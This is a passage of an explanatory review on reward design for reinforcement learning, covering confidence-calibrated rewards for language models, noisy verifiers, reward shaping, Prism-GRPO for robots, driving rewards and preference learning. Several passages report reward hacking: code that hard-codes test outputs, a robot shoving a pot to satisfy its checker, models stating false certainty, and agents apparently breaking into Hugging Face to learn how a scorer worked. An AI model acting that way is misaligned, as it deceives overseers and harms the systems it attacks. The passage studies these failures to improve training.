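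To test whether the reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues trained the model again without letting it reason. On tasks where both scores had ended up low, it did about as well or slightly better without reasoning, with accuracy about 5 points higher on average. On the other tasks, its accuracy was 18 points lower. The written reasoning therefore helped on some tasks but contributed very little on others.

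Training reliably improved both scores on the tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Tasks with high scores before training tended to have high scores after it, especially for sufficiency. This resembles how training settles on whichever kind of success the model already favoured.

Yu and colleagues don't test the assumption that a model's answer is correct more often when its reasoning is sound. Reasoning that the model doesn't use to reach its answer may still be correct, and the model may write sound reasoning mostly on problems it finds easy anyway. But where the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, it is hard to see why rewarding correct answers would improve the reasoning.

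Other studies reach different verdicts partly because they measure different things:

- *Correlation or Causation* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and found that it also improved on logic problems. It interprets this as evidence that the model had learned transferable patterns of reasoning.
- *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found fewer logical errors in individual steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It warns that steps can fit together locally even when the solution as a whole is invalid.
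- *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) trained models that work with both images and text. Their answers became more accurate, but the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning did not change, because correct answers with inconsistent reasoning became much more common.
- *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looked inside models that do arithmetic. It concludes that training changed which outputs they produced, but not how they represented reasoning errors internally.

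Better performance on new logic problems is good evidence that a model has learned something useful, but it doesn't show that each written solution is valid. *Prioritizing the Best* provides a more direct warning, because accuracy rose with no increase in answers that the reasoning supports.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Even a model that reasons well will sometimes not know the answer. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other response, including "I don't know", earns 0, a guess that is right with probability p earns p on average. Guessing therefore earns more on average than saying "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. The reward also gives the model no reason to say that it is guessing.

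Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, along with its answer. They then subtract the squared error of that confidence, known as the *Brier score*:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is

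p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

Its derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the best stated confidence is exactly p. Substituting q = p gives

p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p − p(1 − p) = p²

If the guess has a 30% chance of being right, a model earns 0.09 on average by stating 30% confidence, −0.40 by stating 100%, and 0 by stating 0%.

Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. This isn't true under every confidence score. A common alternative to the squared error, the logarithmic score, adds the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Under this score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly stated as such, earns about −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model states zero confidence, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose. Damani and colleagues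 prove that the squared error avoids this problem, as do other suitable scores that cap the penalty.

Their reward doesn't stop the model from guessing, because p² is still more than 0, but it lets the user see which answers are guesses.

### What the confidence term changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

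They then measured *calibration*, or how well stated confidence matches accuracy. They sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between each bin's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. This average gap, the calibration error, would be 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. The table also shows the average results on six sets of questions that the model had not trained on.

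| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model in the second row was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions, with a calibration error of 0.37, and on 46% of the other questions, with an error of 0.46. The error rate and calibration error would match like this if the model claimed to be almost certain of every answer. The model's calibration error on HotpotQA was lower than the base model's, but apparently only because more of its answers were right. On the other questions, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

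Adding the confidence term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points and nearly eliminated the calibration error. On mathematics, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost the same, at 72.7% compared with 72.9% without it.

Most of the improvement came from adding the confidence term to the reward, rather than from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the model trained with the ordinary reward, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence term had an error of 0.09 even without that extra reasoning.

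A designer could instead keep the reward unchanged and train a second model to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. As the third row shows, this worked almost as well on HotpotQA, and it worked equally well on mathematics. But it requires training and running two large models.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same unfamiliar question, its stated confidences in them often added up to more than 100%. Later work such as *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the squared-error term and tries to improve calibration further.

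The confidence term addresses accidental success from lucky guesses, but not from bad methods that reliably work in training. A model that recalls memorized answers and is right 95% of the time can accurately state 95% confidence and receive an average reward of about 0.90, regardless of the reasoning it writes.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming has the same problem, with tests in place of an answer key. A typical reward is 1 if a change to a program passes all the tests and 0 if it fails any. The tests run the code and check its output, so a change can earn a 1 even if it copies the same fifty lines into three files or nobody else on the project can understand it.

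A software project's maintainers decide whether to accept, or merge, changes to it. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied whether maintainers would merge AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software problems. The maintainers would have rejected some of these changes. A passing test is therefore weaker evidence of good work than a maintainer's approval, because a test checks much less.

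A maintainer may reject a code change that passes its tests because it fixes the bug in a way that is hard to maintain. The result is then correct, but the method is poor. A maintainer may also reject a change because the code contains the tests' expected outputs and returns them without fixing the bug, so the result itself is wrong. More varied tests would expose the hard-coded outputs, but the hard-to-maintain fix could still get a perfect score.

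Faulty checks are common in training too. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were right. Such a checker may reject 12/36 because the listed answer is 1/3. Some AI judges made the opposite mistake, accepting between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step".

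Cai and colleagues show how to correct for such errors when their rates are known. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a right one with probability ρ₁, they replace its verdict R, which is 0 or 1, with

(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an accepted answer earns about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. A right answer earns 1 on average and a wrong one 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But a right answer reached by crossing out the sixes also earns 1 on average, because the average corrected reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

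The correction also assumes that the verifier has the same error rate on every output. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on the output's content, although their methods still helped in tests where this assumption did not hold. If a system learns which phrases make a judge more likely to accept an answer, wrong acceptances could become more frequent as training goes on.

A system that exploits its scorer has to find out something about how the scorer works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. In an investigation published in August 2026, METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys. This conclusion doesn't establish that a success-or-failure reward gave the agents that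 motive.

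## Can a designer write the missing preference into the reward?

If a success-or-failure reward leaves out how a robot should drive, a designer can try adding a term for it. Designers already add terms to such rewards, mostly to speed up learning. An added term can also change which way of driving is best, depending on its form, but the best-known kind is designed never to do so.

### Extra reward that leaves the tie in place

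In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for riding towards its goal, but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with an example in which each step costs 1 point and a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so a bicycle that goes back and forth gains 1 point per round trip and has no incentive to reach the goal.

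Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this with *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is usually higher closer to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, this is the gain in potential. The bicycle now gains 3 for a step forward and loses 3 for a step back, so riding back and forth loses the same 2 points as without the bonus.

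The proof is short. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted extra reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. What remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is 0 wherever an attempt ends, this equals −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the robot started but not on what it did afterwards.

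In the 10 m drive from earlier, let the potential Φ be minus the distance to the goal in metres, so that it is −10 at the start and 0 at the goal. This adds exactly 10 points to the return of both the rough drive and the gentle drive. Without a discount, both returns rise from 1 to 11. With γ = 0.99, the rough drive's return rises from 0.636 to 10.636 and the gentle drive's from 0.466 to 10.466, so the rough drive's return is still 0.17 higher.

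A designer also can't add the preference for gentle driving by giving high speeds a low potential. The robot loses points as it speeds up but gets them back as it slows down, and both drives end at rest. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the ranking of policies stays the same whichever potential the designer chooses, even a wrong one.

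The potential has to be 0 at the end of failed attempts too. Suppose one policy reaches the goal half the time and returns to the start the other half, while another always stops 1 m short of the goal. If a robot that fails keeps the potential of the place where it stopped, the first policy averages 5.5 points without a discount and the second gets 9, although it never succeeds. Setting the potential to 0 at the end fixes this, but then all failures have the same total again, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out.

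Shaping does change the course of learning. Many algorithms keep an estimate, called a *Q-value*, of the return that each action will bring. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values have the potential added. When several ways of succeeding earn the same return, the one the learner settles on depends partly on where training starts, so shaping could affect which it is. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would be the gentle one.

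Shaping does not always speed up learning either. Zhou and colleagues found that an agent collecting four flags in order in a grid world learned far more slowly with one form of shaping than with a plain penalty of −1 per step. With a discount and a negative potential, an agent receives a small reward for staying where it is, so it has less reason to try something new. In the 10 m drive, a robot that stands still at the start receives 0.1 per step from this shaping.

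Bonuses that don't have the potential form can change which behaviour is best, as the bicycle bonus did. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) adds that a bonus paid at every step may favour longer attempts, and that even one paid only once can change which trajectory scores higher. This is useful to a designer who wants a different ranking, as long as the bonus produces the ranking the designer intended.

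### Paying for quality

The simplest way to break the tie is to score each attempt for quality and add a fraction of that score to the reward:

reward = success + λq

Here success is 0 or 1, the *quality term* q runs from 0 to 1, and λ (lambda) is the weight on q. If two policies succeed equally often and there is no discount or step penalty, any λ above zero gives the one with the higher average quality a higher expected reward.

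With a discount, the quality term has to outweigh the reward for speed. At γ = 0.99, the rough drive leads by 0.636 − 0.466 = 0.17. If λ is 0.2 and the designer adds the quality score without discounting it, the gentle drive scores higher only if its quality is more than 0.17/0.2 = 0.85 above the rough drive's, which is most of the scale. A designer who gave the rough drive 0.1 and the gentle one 0.9 would still be training the robot to drive roughly.

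The result is worse if the robot receives the quality score on arrival and that score is discounted too. A gentle drive with perfect quality then returns only 0.466 × 1.2, or about 0.56, while a rough drive with zero quality returns 0.636. The weight λ would have to exceed about 0.37 for even the largest difference in quality to reverse the order. A milder discount helps more than a larger weight. At γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.2, with the quality score undiscounted, a quality difference of 0.15 is enough to reverse the order.

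### Prism-GRPO

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, trained robots with this kind of reward. They started from the method used to train the robot that pushed a can instead of grasping it. That method discards any group of attempts that all get the same reward. A quality term gives the attempts in such a group different scores, so they hoped training would take fewer attempts and produce cleaner ones.

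They set λ to 0.2, so failures score between 0 and 0.2 and successes between 1 and 1.2. For any λ below 1, every success scores higher than every failure.

Deng and colleagues also changed how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose all eight attempts in a group succeed, seven with a quality of 0.5 and one with 0.9, so their rewards are 1.10 and 1.18. GRPO normally divides by the group's standard deviation, which would give the cleaner success an advantage of about +2.6, as much as a lone success among seven failures would get. They instead subtract the average reward of the other attempts and don't divide. The cleaner success then gets +0.08, while a lone success gets +1 if the failures have the same quality as it does.

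The quality score in the main experiments depended on the largest force the robot applied to any object other than the one it was supposed to handle. The four simulated tasks had a two-armed robot lift a pot, move a can beside a pot, hand over a block and hit a block with a hammer. Deng and colleagues trained each version with five random seeds.

Prism-GRPO matched the best average success rate of ordinary GRPO with 22% to 56% fewer attempts, depending on the task, and its attempts were cleaner at that point. The reduction was largest on lifting the pot, where ordinary GRPO at first discarded 70% of its attempts, and later about 20%, because all the attempts in a group had earned the same reward. With the quality term, the discarded share was close to zero at first and about 14% later. Some groups probably still tied because none of their attempts had touched anything they shouldn't.

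To test whether part of the saving came from breaking ties in any way, Deng and colleagues also trained with a random number in place of the quality score. At some weights, this saved 24% or 33% of the attempts on moving the can, but it never reached the target on lifting the pot, and it hardly improved quality. The content of the score evidently mattered, not only that it separated the attempts.

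The next table shows how the result depended on λ. Savings are the reduction in attempts needed to match ordinary GRPO's success rate, with a success counting for less if the robot touched other objects. The gain in quality is in points out of 100.

| λ | Lifting the pot: attempts saved | Gain in quality | Moving the can: attempts saved | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 11 | 41% | 7 |
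| 0.5 | 49% | 14 | 48% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 45% | 15 | 41% | 13 |
| 1 | 25% | 14 | 3% | 16 |
| 2 | 53% | 26 | never matched it | – |

The exact weight made little difference below 1. At 1 and above, where a clean failure can score at least as high as a clumsy success, the results became erratic.

The method also worked with other quality scores on the pot-lifting task. Three scores based on smoothness, such as the number of times a joint reversed direction, cut the number of attempts needed by 25% to 44% and made the motion smoother. When an AI model estimated unwanted contact from images rather than from the simulator's force readings, the benefit was smaller but did not disappear. This matters because real robots often can't measure every contact.

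### A shortcut that the quality term suppressed

On the can task, the instruction was to lift the can and place it beside the pot, but the success check used only the final positions of the two objects. A robot could therefore pass by leaving the can in place and shoving the pot towards it. Deng and colleagues classified a successful attempt as a shove if the robot had moved the pot at least 10 cm.

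Across the five training runs, shoves made up 0.7% to 7.0% of the successes under ordinary GRPO and 0.6% to 1.3% under Prism-GRPO. They were most common under RL-ZVP, at up to 20%. RL-ZVP also gets a training signal from tied groups, but it relies on how uncertain the model was about its actions. It had the highest plain success rate on this task, partly because the checker accepted its shoves.

The quality term penalised hitting the pot, so it happened to cover the shortcut, but it would not have covered others. A robot that slid the can gently into place without touching the pot would still get the top score, even if the designer wanted the can lifted.

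In a test on a real robot, each method had 25 attempts at the can task.

| Result | Ordinary GRPO | RL-ZVP | Prism-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can placed properly | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Pot shoved | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The differences between four and six proper placements and between one shove and none could easily be chance. The difference between RL-ZVP's five shoves and Prism-GRPO's zero is less likely to be chance, though the numbers are small. Deng and colleagues explain that a hard blow moved the pot much farther in simulation than it would in reality, so an attempt that counted as a success in simulation often failed on the real robot.

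### When quality and success pull in different directions

Deng and colleagues prove that their update improves both success and quality, to a first approximation, under one assumption. Let g₁ be the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises success fastest, and g₂ the same for quality. Training moves along g₁ + λg₂. The resulting change in success is proportional to

|g₁|² + λ(g₁ · g₂)

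The first part is never negative. The second is the dot product of the two directions, which is negative if the angle between them is more than 90°. The assumption is that the dot product isn't negative, which roughly means that learning to be careful doesn't make the robot less successful.

The assumption seems reasonable for the four tasks, since a robot that knocks things over often spoils its own attempt. Deng and colleagues found that quality and success were correlated, but acknowledge that this doesn't establish the assumption. A robot may be both cleaner and more successful in easy scenes without either causing the other. Measuring the two directions in a full model would take too many attempts, so they left it as an assumption.

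The 10 m drive shows how it can fail. The gentle drive takes 7.60 s, so a robot allowed 10 s can drive gently and arrive in time. If only 5 s are allowed, the gentle drive fails, and any training towards it reduces success. The conflict also matters more as a robot gets better, because g₁ shrinks when there is little success left to gain, while g₂ may not.

The separate score bands don't prevent this, because they rank individual attempts while training maximizes the average reward over many. A policy can lose some successes and still raise its average by improving the quality of the rest. The table lists three invented policies, their quality averaged over all attempts, and their average reward under three weights.

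| Policy | Success | Quality | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 99% | 0.1 | **0.991** | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| Gentle | 98% | 0.8 | 0.988 | **1.14** | 1.70 |
| Very gentle | 85% | 1.0 | 0.860 | 1.05 | **1.75** |

With all three weights, every success outranks every failure. Yet at λ = 0.9, the policy with the highest combined reward fails on 15% of attempts, although another of these policies fails on only 1%. Since average quality can't rise by more than 1, the success rate of the policy with the highest combined reward can be at most λ below the best available. With λ = 0.2, that still permits a loss of 20 percentage points.

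Rewarding quality in failed attempts might also teach a robot to stand still. A robot that never moves touches nothing, so it gets a perfect quality score and a reward of 0.2, while a clumsy beginner that succeeds 15% of the time with an average quality of 0.2 gets 0.19. Robots did learn to stand still when penalties for large actions stopped them from exploring. Deng and colleagues avoided this problem partly by starting with robots that had already learned from demonstrations.

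Multiplying the quality term by success would remove the reward for standing still, because failures would all score 0. But all the attempts in a group of failures would then tie again, and much of the saving came from those groups early in training. The designer would still have to choose how much success to trade for quality.

### Strict priorities and hard limits

A designer who doesn't want to trade any success for quality can give success strict priority, so that quality only breaks ties between policies with the highest possible chance of success. In the table above, this rule selects the rough policy. The robot never gives up any chance of success for smoothness, but a policy that succeeds just once more in a million attempts will be chosen no matter how much rougher it is.

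Exact ties in success are also rare in practice, and nobody can measure one, so the priority is more useful with a tolerance. If the designer treats all policies within one percentage point of the best success rate as equal, the priority selects the gentle policy. The tolerance brings back the exchange rate between success and gentleness that the strict priority was meant to avoid, but it is in percentage points of success, which people can judge.

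The first aim also has to be success itself, not the discounted return. If it is the discounted return with γ = 0.99, the rough 10 m drive scores higher on it than the gentle one, so quality never affects the choice.

If there are finitely many policies to choose from, a λ smaller than the gap between the best success rate and the next best has the same effect as a strict priority. But designers seldom know that gap, and a very small λ gives the robot little to learn from.

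With a hard constraint, the designer instead sets a minimum for quality, or a maximum for something like acceleration, and the robot maximizes its success rate within that limit. Of the three policies, only the very gentle one meets a minimum quality of 0.9, so it is chosen despite its 85% success rate.

The guarantee covers only the limit. Suppose the designer caps acceleration at 1 m/s² and keeps the discount. The best 10 m drive is then full throttle followed by full braking at the lower cap, which takes 6.32 s and still begins and ends with a jolt. If the cap is 0.3 m/s², even the fastest drive takes 11.5 s, so no robot can arrive within the 10 s allowed. A limit on an average also permits exceptions. An average of at most 0.01 collisions per trip allows a collision on every hundredth trip.

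### Tiered Reward

Where the manner of success can be described as avoiding certain states, there is a way to set the numbers without knowing the environment in detail. Zhou and colleagues sort states into tiers. In the simplest case these are obstacles, goals and a background that contains everything else, and an attempt is over once the robot enters an obstacle or a goal. The rewards for the three tiers must satisfy

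r(obstacle) < r/(1 − γ) < r(goal)

The middle expression is the return from staying in the background forever. Reaching the goal must be worth more than that, and hitting an obstacle must be worth less.

With γ = 0.99 and a reward of −1 per step, staying in the background forever gives a total discounted reward of −100. A collision has to score below −100 so that the robot can't gain by crashing early, as it could in the 10 m drive.

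Any reward that meets the condition leads to a *Pareto-optimal* policy, which means no other policy is at least as good on every measure and better on some. The measures are the chance of having reached a goal by each moment and the chance of having hit an obstacle by then. Ranking the outcomes correctly does not guarantee this. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of rewards for a small grid world with lava in it, always with lava below background and background below the goal. In 90.5% of cases, the resulting policy was not Pareto-optimal.

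But many policies are Pareto-optimal, and they can be very different. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, the background 0 and a collision −0.01, which satisfies the condition. If goals and collisions take about equally long to reach, a robot that reaches the goal in 2 of 100 attempts and crashes in the other 98 scores higher than one that never sets out. The guarantee doesn't rule out the first robot, because that robot reaches the goal more often, so someone still has to decide how many collisions an arrival is worth.

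When two policies succeed equally often, Tiered Reward also ranks the one that arrives sooner as better. By this standard, the gentle 10 m drive is worse than the rough one. To get a gentle drive, the designer would have to put harsh acceleration in a separate, lower tier.

A designer can add more tiers, such as one for each subgoal, but the range of rewards then widens quickly. In an example with six tiers, the rewards run from 0 at the goal to about −17,000 in the worst tier. Neural networks usually need rewards in a small range, but when Zhou and colleagues rescaled theirs to between −1 and 0, the upper tiers became almost indistinguishable. Extra tiers sped up learning in simpler environments, but using more than five slowed it on one navigation task.

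### Preferences that no reward for single steps can express

So far, the difficulty has been to choose the right numbers. For some preferences there are no right numbers. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, which is the usual form in reinforcement learning. They consider three ways in which a designer might describe a task:

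- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should score higher than the rest
- a ranking of policies
- a ranking of trajectories, which can include how the robot reaches the goal as well as whether it does.

For each of the three, they prove that there are tasks which no reward of this form captures.

Their simplest example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction. Any of the four directions is acceptable, so the reward must make both *always left* and *always up* optimal. But then left and up are each a best action in every square, so a robot that goes left in some squares and up in others is also optimal, even though it zigzags. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies must also be optimal.

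The reward can't penalise the zigzag because the state contains only the robot's position. If the state also contained the last direction, the designer could penalise every change. A penalty on jerk also requires adding the previous action to the state, because the robot's speed and current action determine its acceleration but not how much the acceleration has just changed. In principle, a designer can keep adding to the state until it contains the whole history. But the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that learning soon becomes impractical, which is why Abel and colleagues consider only rewards without memory.

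Prism-GRPO avoids this restriction because it scores a whole attempt at once, and its quality term can depend on anything that happened along the way. But even a score for whole attempts can't express every preference. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, no reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. If all three moves get the same average reward, always playing rock does as well as mixing them equally.

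Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure for small environments that the designer knows completely. It finds a suitable reward if there is one and reports if there isn't. The procedure calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. It then looks for a reward that gives all acceptable policies the same return and the others less, by solving a standard kind of problem called a linear program.

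They tried the procedure on the grid world with a dangerous square, here a fire, in which the robot slips sideways 35% of the time. The robot had to learn one of two very cautious policies. Next to the fire, these policies never aim in a direction where a slip could land the robot in it, and they rely on slipping to make progress. With the procedure's reward, the robot quickly learned one of them. With the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a policy slightly different from both, because that reward favors less caution.

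They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all conditions, some of these sets had no suitable reward. A suitable reward existed less often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Because the sets were arbitrary, the share without a suitable reward is weak evidence about the preferences people really have.

They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two rooms but no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know which room the robot will work in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward, even if the preference is clear.

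### The crash rate that a reward accepts

Driving has more requirements than crossing a room, and researchers who train self-driving cars write long rewards for it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on such rewards and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could estimate how the reward scored a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher.

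Knox shows in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* how easily this happens, even when neither reward term looks unreasonable by itself. If a car gets 1 point for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for a crash, covering four stretches and then crashing earns 3 points, while staying parked earns 0.

A reward can also put the trips in the right order and still accept far too many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues look for the chance of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

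G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Here G is the return of each trip. They then convert p into a distance:

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

The fraction is the number of successful trips for each crash, and the 0.5 is for the half trip before it.

In an example from Knox's lecture, a successful trip scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, which ranks the outcomes correctly. But driving and parking have the same expected score when the probability of success, p, is 5/6, or five successful trips for each crash. If a trip is 10 km long, the car should therefore drive as long as it covers more than 55 km between crashes. To raise that threshold to 500,000 km, the designer would need a crash penalty of about 500,000 points, against 10 for arriving.

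Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 4,666 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States do, and its driving would still count as acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes matter less. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used, so it describes the rewards as written better than it predicts the behaviour that training would produce.

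A huge crash penalty may teach the car never to move, but Knox and colleagues say designers can address this by starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Very large penalties can also fail because some training systems limit rewards to a fixed range. If that range is −1 to 1, a crash penalty of a million points counts as a penalty of only 1 point.

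### What else goes wrong when rewards get longer

Knox and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 rewards encouraged behaviour that is usually part of good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. But a car may need to change lanes to keep away from a pedestrian, and a penalty for changing lanes then works against safety. They closely studied eight papers with such rewards, and none of the eight separated these hints about how to drive from the actual aim, or discussed whether the hints might change which policy is best.

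Terms can also overlap. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, the reward counts damage to the car twice. Removing either would leave something out, because repair costs include ordinary wear and a collision can injure people. Even a reward with many terms can lack one that matters, such as a term for the passengers' comfort.

Even progress can be difficult to measure. Suppose the reward is the share of the route that the car completes. A car that always stops halfway then gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. Knox and colleagues prefer the second, because few commuters want to be left halfway to work.

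Most designers set the weights by trial and error. They train a system, look at what it does, adjust the reward and train again. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way, as did 92% of the 24 reinforcement learning experts in a survey Knox reports. Trial and error catches obvious failures, such as cars that drive in circles. But the resulting weights suit the algorithm, the training time and the roads the designer tested them on. In experiments Knox describes, the reward that worked best in one training setup was not always the best in another.

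Knox therefore advises designers to first decide what the reward should measure, without regard to how the system will learn, and to check how it ranks whole trips. If learning is then too slow, they can add hints as a separate term and adjust those freely.

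## Can the missing preference be learned from people or examples?

A designer who can't write down what makes a drive gentle can usually tell which of two drives is gentler. Someone watches two recordings of the robot and picks the gentler one, and a learning system searches for a reward that would explain such choices.

### What a choice between two successes adds

The standard statistical model for this is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each trajectory a score r and assumes that

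P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two trajectories with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If 80% of people prefer the smooth drive to the rough one, e^−(r_A − r_B) is 0.25, so the smooth drive's score is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. Training adjusts a neural network's scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

Suppose people value success plus some quality q of the driving. If drives A and B both reach the goal, their values differ by (1 + q_A) − (1 + q_B) = q_A − q_B, so success cancels out and only the manner of driving is left. A success-or-failure reward leaves out the manner of driving instead, because it gives both arrivals the same score.

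Because of this cancellation, comparisons between successes can't show how much reliability people would give up for a smoother ride, no matter how many comparisons they make. To learn that, the designer would have to ask about other pairs, such as a gentle drive that stops before its destination and a rough one that arrives.

The size of the learned gap measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. The gap is 4.60 if 99% of people mildly prefer the smooth drive, but only 1.39 if 80% prefer it intensely. So a designer who adds the learned score to a success reward still has to choose a weight for it.

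Comparisons also take time. If 80 out of 100 people choose the smooth drive, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.9. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026) note in *TacStyle* that comparisons are easy to make but that a robot may need many rounds of them to learn what someone wants.

### From backflips to named qualities

Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied this method to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compared short video clips while the system was learning. From about 900 comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a motion that is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula.

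Someone comparing two drives may find one smoother and the other safer, and their overall choice doesn't show which quality decided it. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets people name the qualities they care about, such as speed, safety or carefulness, and compare trajectories on each one separately. A reward model then scores a trajectory on whichever quality is named. On six multi-step tasks, four real and two simulated, the paper reports an improvement of 38 percentage points over methods that used sparse rewards or one overall preference.

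*MAPL* (2026) also keeps separate preferences for a legged robot's velocity, stability and smoothness. A reward built from all three produced nearly twice the return of the best pair. Velocity and stability alone produced no improvement in training, so the preference for smoothness, which concerns the manner of walking, apparently helped the robot learn to walk at all.

### Showing the manner and rewarding the result

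People can also show the robot how to move. A demonstration normally contains both a result and a manner, but a designer can use it for the manner alone and leave the result to the ordinary task reward:

reward = w₁ · task + w₂ · style

Peng, Ma and colleagues introduced this combination for simulated characters in *AMP* (2021), short for Adversarial Motion Priors. Their style reward comes from a *discriminator*, a classifier trained to distinguish short stretches of example motion from the character's own. The character gets a higher reward when the discriminator classifies its motion as an example. Because the discriminator receives only short stretches of motion, the examples don't have to show the task. A recording of somebody walking can shape how the character walks to a target that isn't in the recording.

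Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, explain why a classifier can do this work. If a motion makes up a share P of the examples and a share Q of the robot's own behaviour, the ideal discriminator outputs

f = P / (P + Q)

If a motion is four times as common in the examples as in the robot's own movement, f is 0.8. One usual reward is log(f/(1 − f)), which equals log(P/Q) and is about 1.39 in this case. As the robot comes to move like the examples, P/Q approaches 1 and the reward approaches 0. AMP uses a different formula based on the same principle.

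Escontrela, Peng and colleagues applied the idea to a real four-legged robot in 2022. They used motion capture of a dog instead of the long list of penalties engineers usually write to keep such robots from moving unnaturally.

The designer still has to choose the weights, and the robot copies whatever the examples contain. The people who steered the box-packing robot in virtual reality moved it more jerkily than most designers would want, so a discriminator trained on their demonstrations would reward that jerkiness.

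### One robot, several manners

One set of examples can't suit everybody if users want different things. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) train robots to change how they do a task on command. A user can ask for a low or a high grasp, for instance, and neither counts as better. The robots learn by imitation, without any reward.

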